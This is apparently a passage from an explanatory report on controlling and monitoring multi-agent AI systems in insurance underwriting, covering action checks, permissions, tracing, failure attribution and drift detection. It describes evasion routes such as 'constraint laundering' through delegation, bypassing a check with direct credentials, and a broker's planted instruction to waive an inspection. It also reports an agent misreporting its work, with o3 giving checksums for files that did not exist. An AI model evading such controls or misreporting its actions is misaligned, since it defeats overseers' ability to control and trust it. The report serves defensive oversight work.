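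The test replayed old recordings, so the agents could not react to the deletions, for instance by rephrasing a message until it passed. It also covered only privacy and did not test whether agents still follow rules when one delegates work to another. The results support checking agents' intermediate actions, but they cannot show how well such checks would enforce an underwriting guideline.

### A check that the agent cannot skip

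An action check is a program outside the agent that allows, blocks or refers an action before it takes effect. Unlike a penalty in constrained learning, it can stop the first breach. The insurer's check could work in four steps.

1. The binding agent proposes an action in a fixed format, such as "accept the bakery at $13,800 from 1 November".
2. The check collects the facts it needs. It takes the insured value and roof year from the structured record, queries the flood map itself and gets the actuarial premium from the actuaries' formula. Whatever the agent asserts about these facts plays no part.
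3. It evaluates every rule in force on that day.
4. It applies the strictest result. A block outranks a referral, and a referral outranks permission. If a fact is missing or a rule fails to run, the check refers the case.

| Application | Decisive facts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | $3.2 million, roof from 2011, premium 8% below actuarial, no flood zone | Allow |
| Furniture shop | $5.2 million | Refer |
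| Launderette | Roof year unknown | Refer |
| Joinery | Roof from 2003, no inspection | Block |
| Fireworks store | Excluded trade, in a flood zone | Block |

For this to work, the contract system must accept instructions only from the check. If the binding agent also has a password for the contract system, it can bypass the check. Each approval must also cover one exact action, so that an agent approved to issue a contract at a premium of $13,800 cannot issue it at $12,000.

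Alshiekh and colleagues applied this idea to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). Their shield is a program derived from a formal statement of what must never happen and a simplified model of the agent's surroundings. It can either limit the agent to safe actions before it chooses or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one afterwards. Limiting a pricing agent to premiums within the 15% range is a simple shield of the first type.

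A shield can also block an action because of what could happen next. Suppose a quote commits the insurer as soon as the customer agrees to it. If the house has an old roof that hasn't been inspected, a check at acceptance would come too late, but a shield that accounted for the customer's possible reply would block the quote. The guarantee depends on how accurately the shield's model represents its surroundings. If the model omitted the customer's right to accept immediately, the shield would let the quote through.

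Agents built on language models face a much wider range of situations, and few organisations could describe all of them formally. In *AgentSpec* (2026), Wang, Poskitt and Sun offer a small language for writing individual rules instead. Each rule names a triggering event, the conditions to test and the response, which may be to stop the agent or ask a person. The insurer's flood rule would have the trigger "about to accept", the condition "building in a flood zone" and the response "ask an underwriter". The rule's owner can read and change it without modifying the agent.

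Some rules are hard to test in code because they concern a conversation. For example, an insurer might require an agent to explain an exclusion and get the broker's agreement before it accepts. *PolicyGuard* (2026) has a second agent compare the dialogue with the written rules before each change to a record. It reportedly caught a high share of violations and blocked about half as many actions as checks that looked only at the details of the proposed action. Because the second agent is also a language model and may make the same mistakes as the first, it makes sense only for rules that ordinary code cannot test.

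### Two experiments in insurance

In *Governing the Edge*, the system applies its rules at the transitions between agents. Ordinary code checks the application for six hard stops, such as a fleet of more than 20 vehicles or a driver with two serious violations in three years. A local language model assesses four softer warnings. The application reaches the pricing agent only if it passes. If the result is contradictory, the system repeats the check once and then refers the application to a person.

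Its developers used 20 synthetic applications to compare this design with a single prompt to Claude Sonnet and with a chain of agents that checked the rules only at the end.

| Type of application | Single prompt | Check at the end | Rules in the transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple approval | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Warning | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Hard stop | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
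| Unclear, needs a person | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Total correct | 75% | 30% | 70% |
| Average time | 6 seconds | 30 seconds | 269 seconds |

The single prompt missed one of the six hard stops. It quoted $5,200 for a courier firm whose main driver had three serious violations, because the number of violations appeared only in free text. The coded rules caught all six, but that is a difference of one application, and the single prompt was better overall and about 40 times faster. The chain with a check at the end also caught all six but got everything else wrong, as a program that declined every application probably would. The experiment illustrates why code suits hard limits and how little the total score shows about whether a system enforces them. One expert set the correct answers and the applications were invented, so six out of six is not evidence of a general success rate.

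*Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Simulator-Coupled Environments* (Dong, 2025) describes a larger simulation of reinsurance, the cover that insurers buy for their own losses. Specialised agents interpreted 500 synthetic contracts (treaties), then priced them and tested their effect on capital. A governance agent looked for contradictions and breaches of the rules. Dong ran the system with and without its governance and human oversight agents, and also tried a single language model with the same tools.

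| Measure | With governance | Without governance | Single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in interpreting clauses | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Frequency of human intervention | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Variation in price between runs | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Capital efficiency (higher is better) | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

The figures in Dong's table support a relative fall of about 38% in interpretation errors and a third in human intervention with governance. It is unclear whether errors fell from 16% to 10% of clauses, because the table's heading calls all the figures "normalized" and the price variation is clearly relative to a rule-based system set at 1.00. The error and intervention rows may still be plain proportions, since the text defines interpretation error as an error rate and human intervention as a fraction of treaties.

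Without governance, the team of agents misread clauses slightly more often than the single model did, so dividing the work did not by itself improve accuracy in this simulation. The comparison removes two agents at once, so it cannot separate their effects. Fewer interventions are also ambiguous, because a system may be making fewer mistakes or detecting fewer of them. Most importantly for an insurer, the table does not include a count of breaches. Dong mentions that the system without governance occasionally broke capital or portfolio limits, but gives no rate.

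Dong designed the treaties, the correct answers, the rules and the agents. Such a simulation can show that the parts work together and that removing one matters under the designer's assumptions, but not how the system would handle a badly drafted treaty that the generator never produces. The governance layer was also an agent built on a language model, so the results are not evidence about checks written in ordinary code.

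### Permissions and delegated authority

Permissions determine which agents may propose an acceptance for checking. Each agent can access only the data and actions its job requires. The insurer's intake agent, for example, can read applications and write the structured record but cannot access the contract system. No agent can edit the rules, the list of excluded trades or its own permissions.

Instructions can support limits on an agent's permissions but cannot replace them. In *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, the drafting agent's prompt forbids binding decisions, but the firmer safeguard is that its output format has no field for them.

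Authority should shrink each time one agent gives work to another. Suppose the binding agent starts a helper to fetch an inspection report. The helper needs to read one report for one application, perhaps for an hour, and has no reason to inherit the power to accept contracts. In set notation,

helper's authority = binding agent's authority ∩ authority the task needs,

where ∩ means that the helper gets only what appears on both sides. The binding agent therefore cannot hand on a power it lacks, and a helper with a narrow task does not receive powers it could misuse.

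*SARC* (2026) describes how delegation can widen an agent's authority. An agent that is barred from an action can get it done by calling a second agent that is not barred from it. The framework calls this "constraint laundering", and its remedy is to make the second agent inherit the first one's hard limits. The second agent may also have a login that gives more access than the first is allowed. The framework therefore runs each tool call with only the permissions shared by every agent in the chain of requests.

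Even an agent that isn't looking for a way round a rule can carry out a request from someone who had no right to make it, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. Suppose a broker writes in an application, "Head office has waived the inspection, please accept today." The intake agent copies the sentence into its summary, and the binding agent treats it as an instruction. The contract system then issues the contract because the request came from an agent that is allowed to accept applications. Reid and colleagues also include malicious instructions among the things that can spread between linked agents.

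The intersection of permissions has to apply when one agent asks another to act, not when it only supplies information. The intake agent has no power to accept, so if that limit carried over to everyone who used its record, the insurer could never accept anything. The workflow software should therefore assign each case to the binding agent under the insurer's own authority, and the record should supply only facts. A sentence from a broker then cannot waive an inspection, and the action check still looks for an inspection report.

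The system also needs to check permission again at the moment of each privileged action. Suppose an application to insure a warehouse for $4.8 million passes at 10:00. The broker raises the value to $5.3 million at 10:20, and the binding agent tries to accept at 10:30. If the agent can reuse the 10:00 approval, the insurer has a breach. In the design by Li and colleagues, each proposal carries a reference to the state of the rules and permissions it relied on, and the check rejects out-of-date references. The insurer would need the reference to include the version of the application as well.

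### What a correct check can still let through

An action check tests the facts it receives, and those facts can be wrong. *Governing the Edge* acknowledges that its hard stops rely on fields that a language model extracted from the application. Suppose that 1,200 of the insurer's 12,000 applications a year concern roofs over 20 years old without an inspection, and that the intake agent misreads 1% of those roofs as newer. Then 12 applications get past the rule each year, while the check's statistics show no breach. The insurer can reduce that number by taking facts from public records where they exist and by having a second reader extract the roof year independently, though neither removes an error in the original document.

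Rules can also contradict each other. Suppose the insurer introduces a minimum premium of $2,500. A small kiosk has an actuarial premium of $1,800, so the 15% range ends at $2,070 and no premium satisfies both rules. The check will block every quote for the kiosk, and an agent told to finish the job may look for another way to do it. Before the new rule takes effect, a program can try many combinations of facts and list those that leave no permitted action. The rule's owner then has to decide which rule takes precedence.

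A missing rule is harder to find because no check fails. The insurer's list of excluded trades may predate electric bicycle repair, so the check lets an agent accept a workshop full of lithium batteries. The insurer could instead list the permitted trades and refer all others. This would catch trades nobody thought about, but it would also mean more referrals. It would still fail if the intake agent filed the workshop under a permitted trade such as "bicycle shop".

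Limits on single contracts give people a reason to divide large risks. If a customer wants to insure a $12 million warehouse and the broker submits three applications for $4 million each, all three pass. The check should therefore add up the values of all contracts and open applications at the same address. If three copies of the binding agent handle the applications at the same moment, each may find no other contract at that address, so the software has to reserve the amount when the first copy proposes to accept, before the others can proceed. A broker may still get past this check by giving three slightly different addresses.

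Permitted actions can add up to harm even when nobody is evading the rules. The insurer could accept 300 workshops in one town, each worth $2 million and within the guideline, and have $600 million exposed to a single storm. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) makes a related point about agents in a formal model, where safety "is not compositional", meaning that a system can be unsafe even if every agent in it is safe when tested alone.

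Budgets deal with part of this problem. The insurer could allow at most $400 million of insured value in any one storm district and have the check refer the 201st workshop. A monthly budget for discounts would similarly limit a slow slide towards the lowest permitted premium. But someone has to choose what to count. A budget by district or by month would not have stopped the pricing agent from filling the portfolio with badly wired bakeries, because the insurer had no record of the wiring.

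## Recording what agents did and tracing a failure

When an action check lets an old roof through because it received a false year, the insurer has to find out where that year came from, using only what its software saved at the time.

Suppose that in October 2026 the insurer accepts a print shop without an inspection. A few weeks later a storm damages the building, and the loss adjuster finds that the roof is 31 years old.

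### What to record

The insurer's software saves an entry for every step an agent or program takes. For the step in which the binding agent accepted the print shop, the entry might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Application 8841 |
| Agent instance | Binding agent, copy 3 |
| Responsible owner | Head of property underwriting |
| Model and prompt version | Supplier's model of 4 August 2026; prompt 17 |
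| Guideline version | In force from 1 January 2026 |
| Inputs | Full text of everything the model received |
| Handoffs | Structured record from intake; quote from pricing |
| Tool calls | Request to accept, with the reply |
| Rule results | Rule 2: roof year 2013, allow; the other rules likewise |
| Action | Accepted at $11,400 |
| Final outcome | Added in November: storm claim, roof 31 years old |

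A learning agent's record needs another field, because the program version alone does not determine the agent's behaviour. For the pricing agent, the software saves the estimated chances of winning as they stood when the agent made the quote. For the intake agent, it saves the notes about the broker that went into the prompt.

Saving only agents' outputs leaves many failures unexplained, although it would be cheaper than keeping complete records. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 184 failures from an earlier dataset that contained only outputs, and judged that developers could not reliably find the cause in at least 21% of them. They then collected 220 failures with complete records. A program built on a language model found the exact failing step in 30% of these when it had the complete records, and in 17% when it lacked the agents' inputs and the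 description of the system.

A fault planted in a payment system in *TRACE* (2026) shows why it is useful to record the guideline version. An outdated instruction file gave a limit of $50,000 instead of the current $25,000, so an agent following it would let a $45,000 invoice skip procurement review. Without a record of the version, an investigator might conclude that the agent had ignored the rule and try to fix the wrong thing.

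### Joining the entries into one trace

The four agents may run on different machines, so their entries need shared identifiers. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for records of software activity, calls the record of one operation a span. Each span carries a trace ID, which is the same for the whole run, as well as its own ID and the ID of the span that started it. From these, a program can rebuild the order and nesting of the steps:

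```
handle application 8841
    invoke_agent: intake
    invoke_agent: risk
        execute_tool: building register
    invoke_agent: pricing
    invoke_agent: binding
        execute_tool: action check
            contract system
```

Every handoff has to include the trace ID. If the intake agent leaves its record in a shared folder and the risk agent picks it up without the ID, the insurer gets two unconnected traces. Every span also needs the case number, because an application that waits a week for an inspection may produce several traces.

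OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* supply standard names for much of this, including the agent's ID and version, the conversation, the model requested and the model that produced the response. Recording both models helps because a request for a general model name can go to a newer version than the one the insurer tested. The insurer still has to add its own fields for the guideline version, the owner and the rule results. It should also number the running copies of the binding agent, since they may all share one agent ID. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the remaining gaps.

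The conventions remain unfinished. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider and version 1.41 added a span for a whole workflow. Wang (2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from there by 21 August. An insurer that adopts them now should record which version each trace uses, because a search for an old field name may miss newer records.

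### Privacy, retention and protection against alteration

The conventions leave out prompts and messages unless an organisation opts in to recording them. This keeps customers' names and bank details out of systems that many technicians can open, but it also omits the inputs that an investigator needs. The insurer can store the full text separately, with access for a few investigators, and put only a reference to it in the trace.

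How long to keep the records depends on how late a question can arise. The print shop's contract runs for a year, and a dispute over a claim may last much longer, so traces deleted after 90 days would often be gone when someone needs them. But privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation limit how long a firm may keep personal data. The insurer can therefore set different periods for different fields, and delete a bank account number long before a roof year.

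To detect later alterations, the software can chain the entries together with a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if the data change:

fingerprint of entry n = hash(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1).

Editing an old entry changes its fingerprint and breaks every link after it. An administrator who controls the whole log could still recalculate the chain, so the insurer should send the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every day. If the entries hold only the fingerprint of each stored document, the insurer can delete a customer's documents without breaking the chain.

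A fingerprint shows that an entry has not changed, but not that it was true when written. The surrounding software should therefore write the record rather than the agents, because agents can misreport their own work. In the AI Village, for example, o3 gave checksums for files that did not exist.

### The print shop's roof

The investigator opens the trace for application 8841 and finds these steps.

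| Step | Agent or program | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intake agent | Read the handwritten roof age "31" as 13 and recorded the roof year as 2013, status "found" |
| 2 | Risk agent | Looked up the building register, which gave 1995; logged a conflict; passed on only an expected loss of $7,200 |
| 3 | Pricing agent | Quoted $11,400, 5% below the actuarial premium of $12,000 |
| 4 | Binding agent | Proposed to accept |
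| 5 | Action check | Took the roof year 2013 from the structured record, calculated an age under 20 years and allowed the acceptance |
| 6 | Contract system | Issued the contract |

Working backwards, the investigator sees that the check used 2013, that this value came from the intake agent's record and that the scanned form shows 31. The investigator then searches the trace for 1995 and finds the register's reply and the risk agent's warning. The warning stayed in the log because the handoff to the pricing agent had no field for it.

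Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, offer a definition that settles who was responsible. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. An agent's error at one step is decisive if

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with that step corrected) = 0.

If several errors are decisive, they choose the earliest, which here is the intake agent's misreading. Chen and colleagues instead hold a later component responsible if it had the explicit job of catching the mistake and missed it, because until then the system could still have recovered. They would hold the risk agent responsible if the insurer had given it the job of reporting conflicts.

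One could also blame the design of the action check, which relied on the intake agent's record although a public register was available. The rule's owner chose that design and remains accountable whichever agent made the first mistake. Each answer leads to a different repair: better reading of handwriting, a conflict field in the handoff, or a check that queries the register. Querying the register would stop misread roof years from any source, so the earliest error isn't necessarily the best one to fix.

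Experts disagree in the same way about real traces. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three specialists went through 289 traces and marked every step they thought contributed to the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three specialists, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Some of this disagreement may be because specialists missed steps, but they also had different ideas of the right approach. For example, one specialist expected a web search first and saw a mistake where another accepted starting with code.

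### Rerunning the case with one step corrected

The insurer can test each answer by restoring the case to just before a step, replacing that step with a correct one and letting the agents continue. *DoVer* (2025) automates this for language-model agents by proposing which step was faulty, editing it and comparing the new result with the old one.

The comparison needs a control, because agents built on language models can behave differently from one run to the next even when nothing has changed. In one setup tested in *MASIF* (2026), 42.1% of failed cases succeeded when rerun with the original step left in place, and correcting the step brought no clear further benefit. *ReplayRCA* (2026) therefore pairs every correction with a "placebo", in which the original action goes through the same procedure. Suppose the insurer runs each version 20 times and counts how often each one wrongly accepts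 the print shop.

| Correction | Original step kept | Step corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Intake agent records 1995 | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Risk agent passes on the conflict | 19 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Action check takes the year from the register | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

All three corrections make a large difference, so each of the three answers has support. The middle row also shows that a warning alone is a weak repair, since in five runs the binding agent proposed to accept despite the warning and the check still used 2013. Zhang and colleagues' definition would miss this weakness because it assumes that later steps respond correctly once an error is gone, whereas a rerun shows how the agents respond.

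A rerun's reliability depends on how accurately the original case is restored. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a method in which software feeds the recorded results back to the agents up to the chosen step and stops if a request does not match the record. Everything after that step runs live and may differ for unrelated reasons. *ReplayRCA* avoids much of this variation by using a simulated environment that always gives the same reply to the same action. The insurer's environment changes over time. The register may have corrected its entry, the pricing agent has learned from thousands of later quotes, and the supplier may have withdrawn the model. The insurer therefore needs saved copies of the replies and of the pricing agent's estimates, and a test copy of the contract system so that no rerun issues a second contract. If the old model is no longer available, a rerun can show only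 how its successor would have handled the case.

### Automated attribution

Investigating a failure by hand is slow. Zhang and colleagues assembled the Who&When dataset from 184 failures of 127 multi-agent systems working on general research questions. Most of the systems were generated by an algorithm. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total identifying the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers.

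The researchers then tried three ways of giving the job to a language model, mainly GPT-4o. The model read the whole trace at once, read it step by step until it found an error, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining trace contained the error. Reading the whole trace at once was the most accurate way to name the agent, at 53.5%. Reading step by step was the most accurate way to find the exact step, at 14.2%, compared with about 12% for random guessing. On the longest traces, with 93 to 130 steps, the accuracy of all three methods was close to zero.

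Results on the same dataset have since improved considerably. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first has a model map which steps used information from which earlier ones. The model then marks suspicious steps, traces their effects and sources, and picks the step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In one trace, a web agent retrieved a correct table of films, a second agent misread it four steps later, and the final answer repeated the wrong count. The method correctly picked the misreading. Part of the improvement comes from newer models, since the best of the three 2025 methods reaches 31.5% accuracy in identifying the exact step when it uses the same model with which DeFA reaches 52.7%.

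| Source | Failures | Agent named correctly | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues, same dataset | 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, full records and reruns | 220 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench* | 1,140 | 51.1% | 24.1% |

The last row comes from much longer traces, averaging 156 steps. Its 51.1% score for identifying the agent at fault is only about 11 points above the 40.3% that always naming the role most often at fault in each type of task would have scored.

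Deng and colleagues also report 80.3% accuracy in identifying the exact step on a sample from Who&When Pro. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the makers of that dataset injected one error into each of a set of successful runs, so they know the cause for certain. But injected errors can leave traces that natural ones do not. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found that in one of the dataset's systems, the agent's written reasoning stopped after the injected error. A rule that always picked the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time, regardless of what the reasoning said. High scores on injected errors are therefore weak evidence that a method would find the print shop's misread roof.

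An insurer could use such a tool to suggest where an investigator should look first, but not to decide an individual case, since even the best method on Who&When identifies the wrong step nearly half the time. The tool may be more dependable over many cases. In one mature system that Zhang and colleagues studied, all three of their methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures.

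### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which can help an investigator. If the intake agent wrote "the owner gives the roof's age as 13 years", it misread the form rather than subtracting incorrectly. Xu and Gao measured how much such text helped three language models find injected errors in a text game. The models found 56% to 59% of the faulty steps when they had the reasoning, and that share fell by 42 to 46 percentage points when the researchers removed it.

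That experiment shows that reasoning helps to locate an error, but the reasoning may not fully explain the cause. The model generates this text, and it can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its action or leave out something that did affect it. Some suppliers also return only a summary of the reasoning. In *Unfinished-Bench*, agents often wrote down a rule and then broke it, so a correct statement of the rule does not show that the agent's action depended on it.

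The insurer can test a suspected influence on an agent by changing it and running the agent again. Suppose the intake agent had a stored note that this broker "mostly insures recently renovated buildings", but never mentioned the note in its written reasoning. The agent reads the print shop's form correctly in 4 of 20 attempts with the note in its prompt, and in 18 of 20 without it. The note therefore contributed to the misreading, and an investigator who relied on the written reasoning would have missed it.

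### When an investigation finds no cause

Sometimes the record is incomplete. If the software had not saved the register's reply, nobody would know that the risk agent had received the right year, and the investigation would end with the intake agent. Studying the trace for longer cannot recover data that was never saved, so the fix is to record more next time.

In other cases the trace contains the evidence, but it is hard to find. The traces in *LongRCA Bench* are complete, yet typically 48 steps follow the original error. When two people independently studied the same trace to find that error, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of comparisons their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Better search tools and a second investigator can help.

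Some harm has no single decisive step. When the pricing agent filled the portfolio with badly wired bakeries, correcting any one quote would have changed almost nothing. Each trace on its own looks like a case that went well, and the insurer can see the pattern only by comparing many contracts.

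## Detecting drift and breaches

When no single trace contains the fault, the insurer has to compare many cases over time. Drift is a change in inputs, behaviour or outcomes relative to a reference period, such as the month after validation. Some drift is harmless, and some is intended, since the insurer built the pricing agent to change its quotes. Monitoring also has to detect breaches, which can happen on the first day, before anything has drifted.

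### Four things to watch

| What to watch | Measures for the insurer | When the figures arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Shares of each trade, building age and insured value; share of forms without a roof year | Same day |
| Agent behaviour | Shares accepted, referred and declined; distance of quotes from the actuarial premium; acceptances that the action check blocked | Same day |
| Interaction between agents | Handoffs that the receiving program rejected; conflicts between the intake record and the building register; messages per case | Same day |
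| Outcomes | Overrides by underwriters; breaches that auditors find; claims | Days for overrides, months or years for claims |

These measures are most useful in combination. Suppose the referral rate rises from 30% to 36% in a week. If the share of addresses in flood zones also rose, the binding agent is probably applying the guideline correctly to different buildings. If the mix of buildings looks unchanged but rejected handoffs have doubled, the supplier may have replaced the intake agent's model.

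The average distance from the actuarial premium can stay the same while the pricing agent's quotes change. It is −5% if the agent quotes 5% below the premium on every contract, and also if half the quotes are 15% below and half are 5% above. In the second case, half the quotes are at the guideline's limit, so the insurer should also track the share of quotes close to the limit.

Monitoring that only counts technical errors can also miss wrong decisions. The prototype in *Governing the Edge* logs eight kinds of failure for each agent, including timeouts, failed tool calls and missing fields. None occurred in the 20 test applications, but the system decided six of them wrongly.

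The Financial Stability Board's June draft suggested that firms may need to regularly assess agents' specific actions as well as their final outputs. Blocked actions are a good example. If the binding agent usually proposes five forbidden acceptances a week and now proposes 40, the action check may stop all of them, so the guideline is not broken. But the insurer now depends much more heavily on that check, and the increase is an early sign that something upstream has changed.

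### Why claims come too late

Claims reveal a wrong loss estimate slowly, as with the underpriced bakeries, so they cannot be the only measure. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes the same difficulty for lenders. A bank that expects five of 100 new customers to default within a year can check that forecast only when the year is over. In the meantime, it looks for changes in the kind of customer who applies.

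Suppose the risk agent predicts 90 fires a year across the insurer's 6,000 contracts, but the true average is 108. By chance alone, the yearly count has a standard deviation of about √90 = 9.5. An excess of 18 fires is less than two standard deviations, so after a full year the insurer could do little more than suspect that the prediction was too low. By then it would also have sold another year's contracts at premiums that were too low. Claims also provide no information about the applicants the binding agent declined.

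When outcomes are scarce, the Financial Stability Board recommends comparing a model's output with that of another model, ideally one that uses different data or methods. The insurer's actuaries could keep a simple table of loss rates by trade and building type and compare it with the risk agent's estimates every month. They would see a widening gap within weeks, but someone would still have to find out whether the table or the agent was wrong.

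### Measuring a shift in decisions

Banks often measure drift with the population stability index (PSI):

PSI = sum over all categories of (a − b) × ln(a ÷ b).

Here a is a category's current share, b is its share in the reference period and ln is the natural logarithm. A category adds zero if its share is unchanged and a positive amount otherwise, so increases and decreases cannot cancel out. The insurer can apply the index to the binding agent's decisions.

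| Decision | Reference share (b) | Current share (a) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 60% | 70% | 0.0154 |
| Refer | 30% | 22% | 0.0248 |
| Decline | 10% | 8% | 0.0045 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.0447 |

As a rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, and an index of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. The insurer would get no alarm, because its index is about 0.045.

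However, if each period contains 1,000 applications, chance is a very unlikely explanation for the rise in acceptances. A standard test divides the change by the variation to expect from chance, using the average acceptance rate of 65%:

z = (0.70 − 0.60) ÷ √(0.65 × 0.35 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 4.7.

If nothing had changed, z would lie between −3 and 3 more than 99% of the time. The test assumes that applications are independent, so it would exaggerate the evidence of a change if, for example, one broker had sent in applications for 150 nearly identical shops.

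The rule of thumb misses this because it does not depend on the number of cases or categories, a weakness that du Pisanie and colleagues stress. They describe how to calculate a suitable threshold. A program draws random samples from the reference shares, calculates the index for each and finds the value that only 5% of samples exceed. For the insurer's three categories, that value is about 0.006 with 1,000 cases but about 0.06 with 100. An index of 0.045 is therefore strong evidence of change in the larger sample but could easily be chance in the smaller one.

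With very large samples, the test has the opposite fault and flags changes too small to matter. In an example by du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test finds this change statistically significant, although few bankers would care about it. The insurer should therefore check both whether a change exceeds chance and whether it is large enough to matter. In the insurer's case the change does matter, because 100 more applications a month go through without an underwriter.

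The index also becomes infinite if a category is empty in one period, for instance in a month with no declined applications. Merging rare categories avoids this, but the insurer can't then see changes among them.

A clear change in decisions does not prove that the agent has changed, because the mix of applications may have changed instead. Suppose the binding agent accepts 80% of applications for small buildings and 40% of those for large ones. It accepts 60% overall if half the applications are for small buildings, and 70% if three quarters are. The insurer can tell a change in the agent from a change in the mix by comparing acceptance rates within each group.

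Changes in the recorded inputs can be misleading too. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a new lender that checks everyone's credit file. Each customer then has one more enquiry on record and looks riskier, although nobody's finances have changed. Similarly, if a new version of the intake agent's model recorded the "last renovation" date as the roof year, the insured roofs would suddenly appear newer. Comparing a few dozen records with the original forms would reveal the mistake.

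The choice of reference period matters most for an agent that learns in small steps. Suppose acceptances rise by one percentage point a month, from 60% to 70%, while referrals and refusals fall steadily. If the insurer compares each month with the one before, the index never reaches 0.001. The insurer should keep the shares from the last validation as its reference and replace them only when the agent's owner approves the new behaviour.

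### Small changes that persist

A cumulative sum adds up small deviations that would not trigger an alarm individually:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k).

x_t is the measurement in week t, and k is a level slightly above normal. The sum S_t grows while measurements stay above k, shrinks when they fall below it, and never goes below zero. An alarm goes off when S_t exceeds a chosen limit.

Suppose underwriters recheck 100 of the binding agent's decisions each week and normally override 5% of them. The insurer wants to detect a rise to 8%, so it sets k to 6.5%, halfway between the two rates, and the alarm limit to 5.

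| Week | Override rate | Rate − 6.5 | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 8% | +1.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 6% | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 9% | +2.5 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 8% | +1.5 | 5.5 |

The alarm goes off in week five, although no week reached 10%, a threshold the insurer might have used instead. On average, both methods would detect a lasting rise to 8% in roughly four weeks, but the cumulative sum causes fewer false alarms. If the true override rate stays at 5%, the cumulative sum gives a false alarm about every year and a half, while the 10% threshold gives one about every eight months.

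The same method suits the pricing agent's average discount, which can drift slowly for months. But the limit and k have to match the number of cases. If underwriters rechecked only 50 decisions a week, the weekly rate would vary more, and the same settings would cause a false alarm about once every five months.

A falling override rate also needs attention because it is as ambiguous as a reviewing agent's high approval rate. The Financial Stability Board suggests that firms analyse patterns in overrides and assess whether human reviewers provide effective oversight.

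### Breaches that are too rare to count

A hard limit allows no breaches, so the insurer cannot wait for a trend. It also cannot rely on the action check's statistics, which don't include breaches caused by misread facts. Auditors therefore have to compare a random sample of accepted applications with the original documents.

Suppose an audit of 300 acceptances finds no breach. If the true breach rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. That chance is 5% when p is about 1%, so the upper 95% bound on the breach rate is about 1%. For n clean cases, the bound is roughly 3 ÷ n. The insurer accepts about 7,200 applications a year, so a clean audit of 300 is compatible with as many as 72 or so breaches a year. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean cases.

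The bound also assumes that auditors notice every breach. If they notice only 80%, the bound rises to about 1.25%. It also applies only to all acceptances taken together. If ten of the 300 buildings had old roofs, the bound for old roofs alone would be about 26%. The insurer can deal with this by auditing a larger share of the cases in which a breach would be most harmful.

A random audit is a poor way to find very rare breaches. If 12 of the 7,200 acceptances rest on a misread roof year, an audit of 300 has a 60% chance of missing all 12. Comparing every recorded roof year with the building register would find most of them. But a targeted search covers only errors someone has thought of, so the insurer needs random audits too.

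### Most alarms can be false

A program that screens every action avoids the limits of a small sample. Suppose 0.5% of 10,000 actions are breaches, and a detector catches 95% of the breaches but wrongly flags 2% of the permitted actions.

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches | 50 | about 48 |
| Permitted actions | 9,950 | 199 |

Only 19% of the 247 alarms are real, although the detector's error rates look good. Because there are so many permitted actions, reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few breaches. With a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, only about 20 alarms would be false, and roughly 70% of all alarms would be real.

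The insurer could also send each flagged action to a second detector. If the second one catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 5% of permitted actions, about 43 real alarms and 10 false ones remain. But the two detectors together miss about seven breaches, instead of the two or three missed by the first alone. This calculation assumes that the detectors make independent mistakes, which is doubtful if both run on language models.

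Statistical monitoring adds its own false alarms. An insurer that tests 20 measures a week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should expect an average of one a week even if nothing changes. It can reduce false alarms by using stricter thresholds or tracking fewer measures. Otherwise the people who receive the alarms may soon stop reading them carefully.

### Language models as graders

Some faults are hard to detect with ordinary code, such as a misleading explanation to a broker. Firms can have a language model grade these cases, but they should not take its scores at face value. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct them with a set of cases that people have also graded. This set provides two figures. Sensitivity is the share of correct cases that the grader marks as correct, and specificity is the share of wrong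 cases that it marks as wrong. The corrected estimate is

true accuracy = (raw score + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

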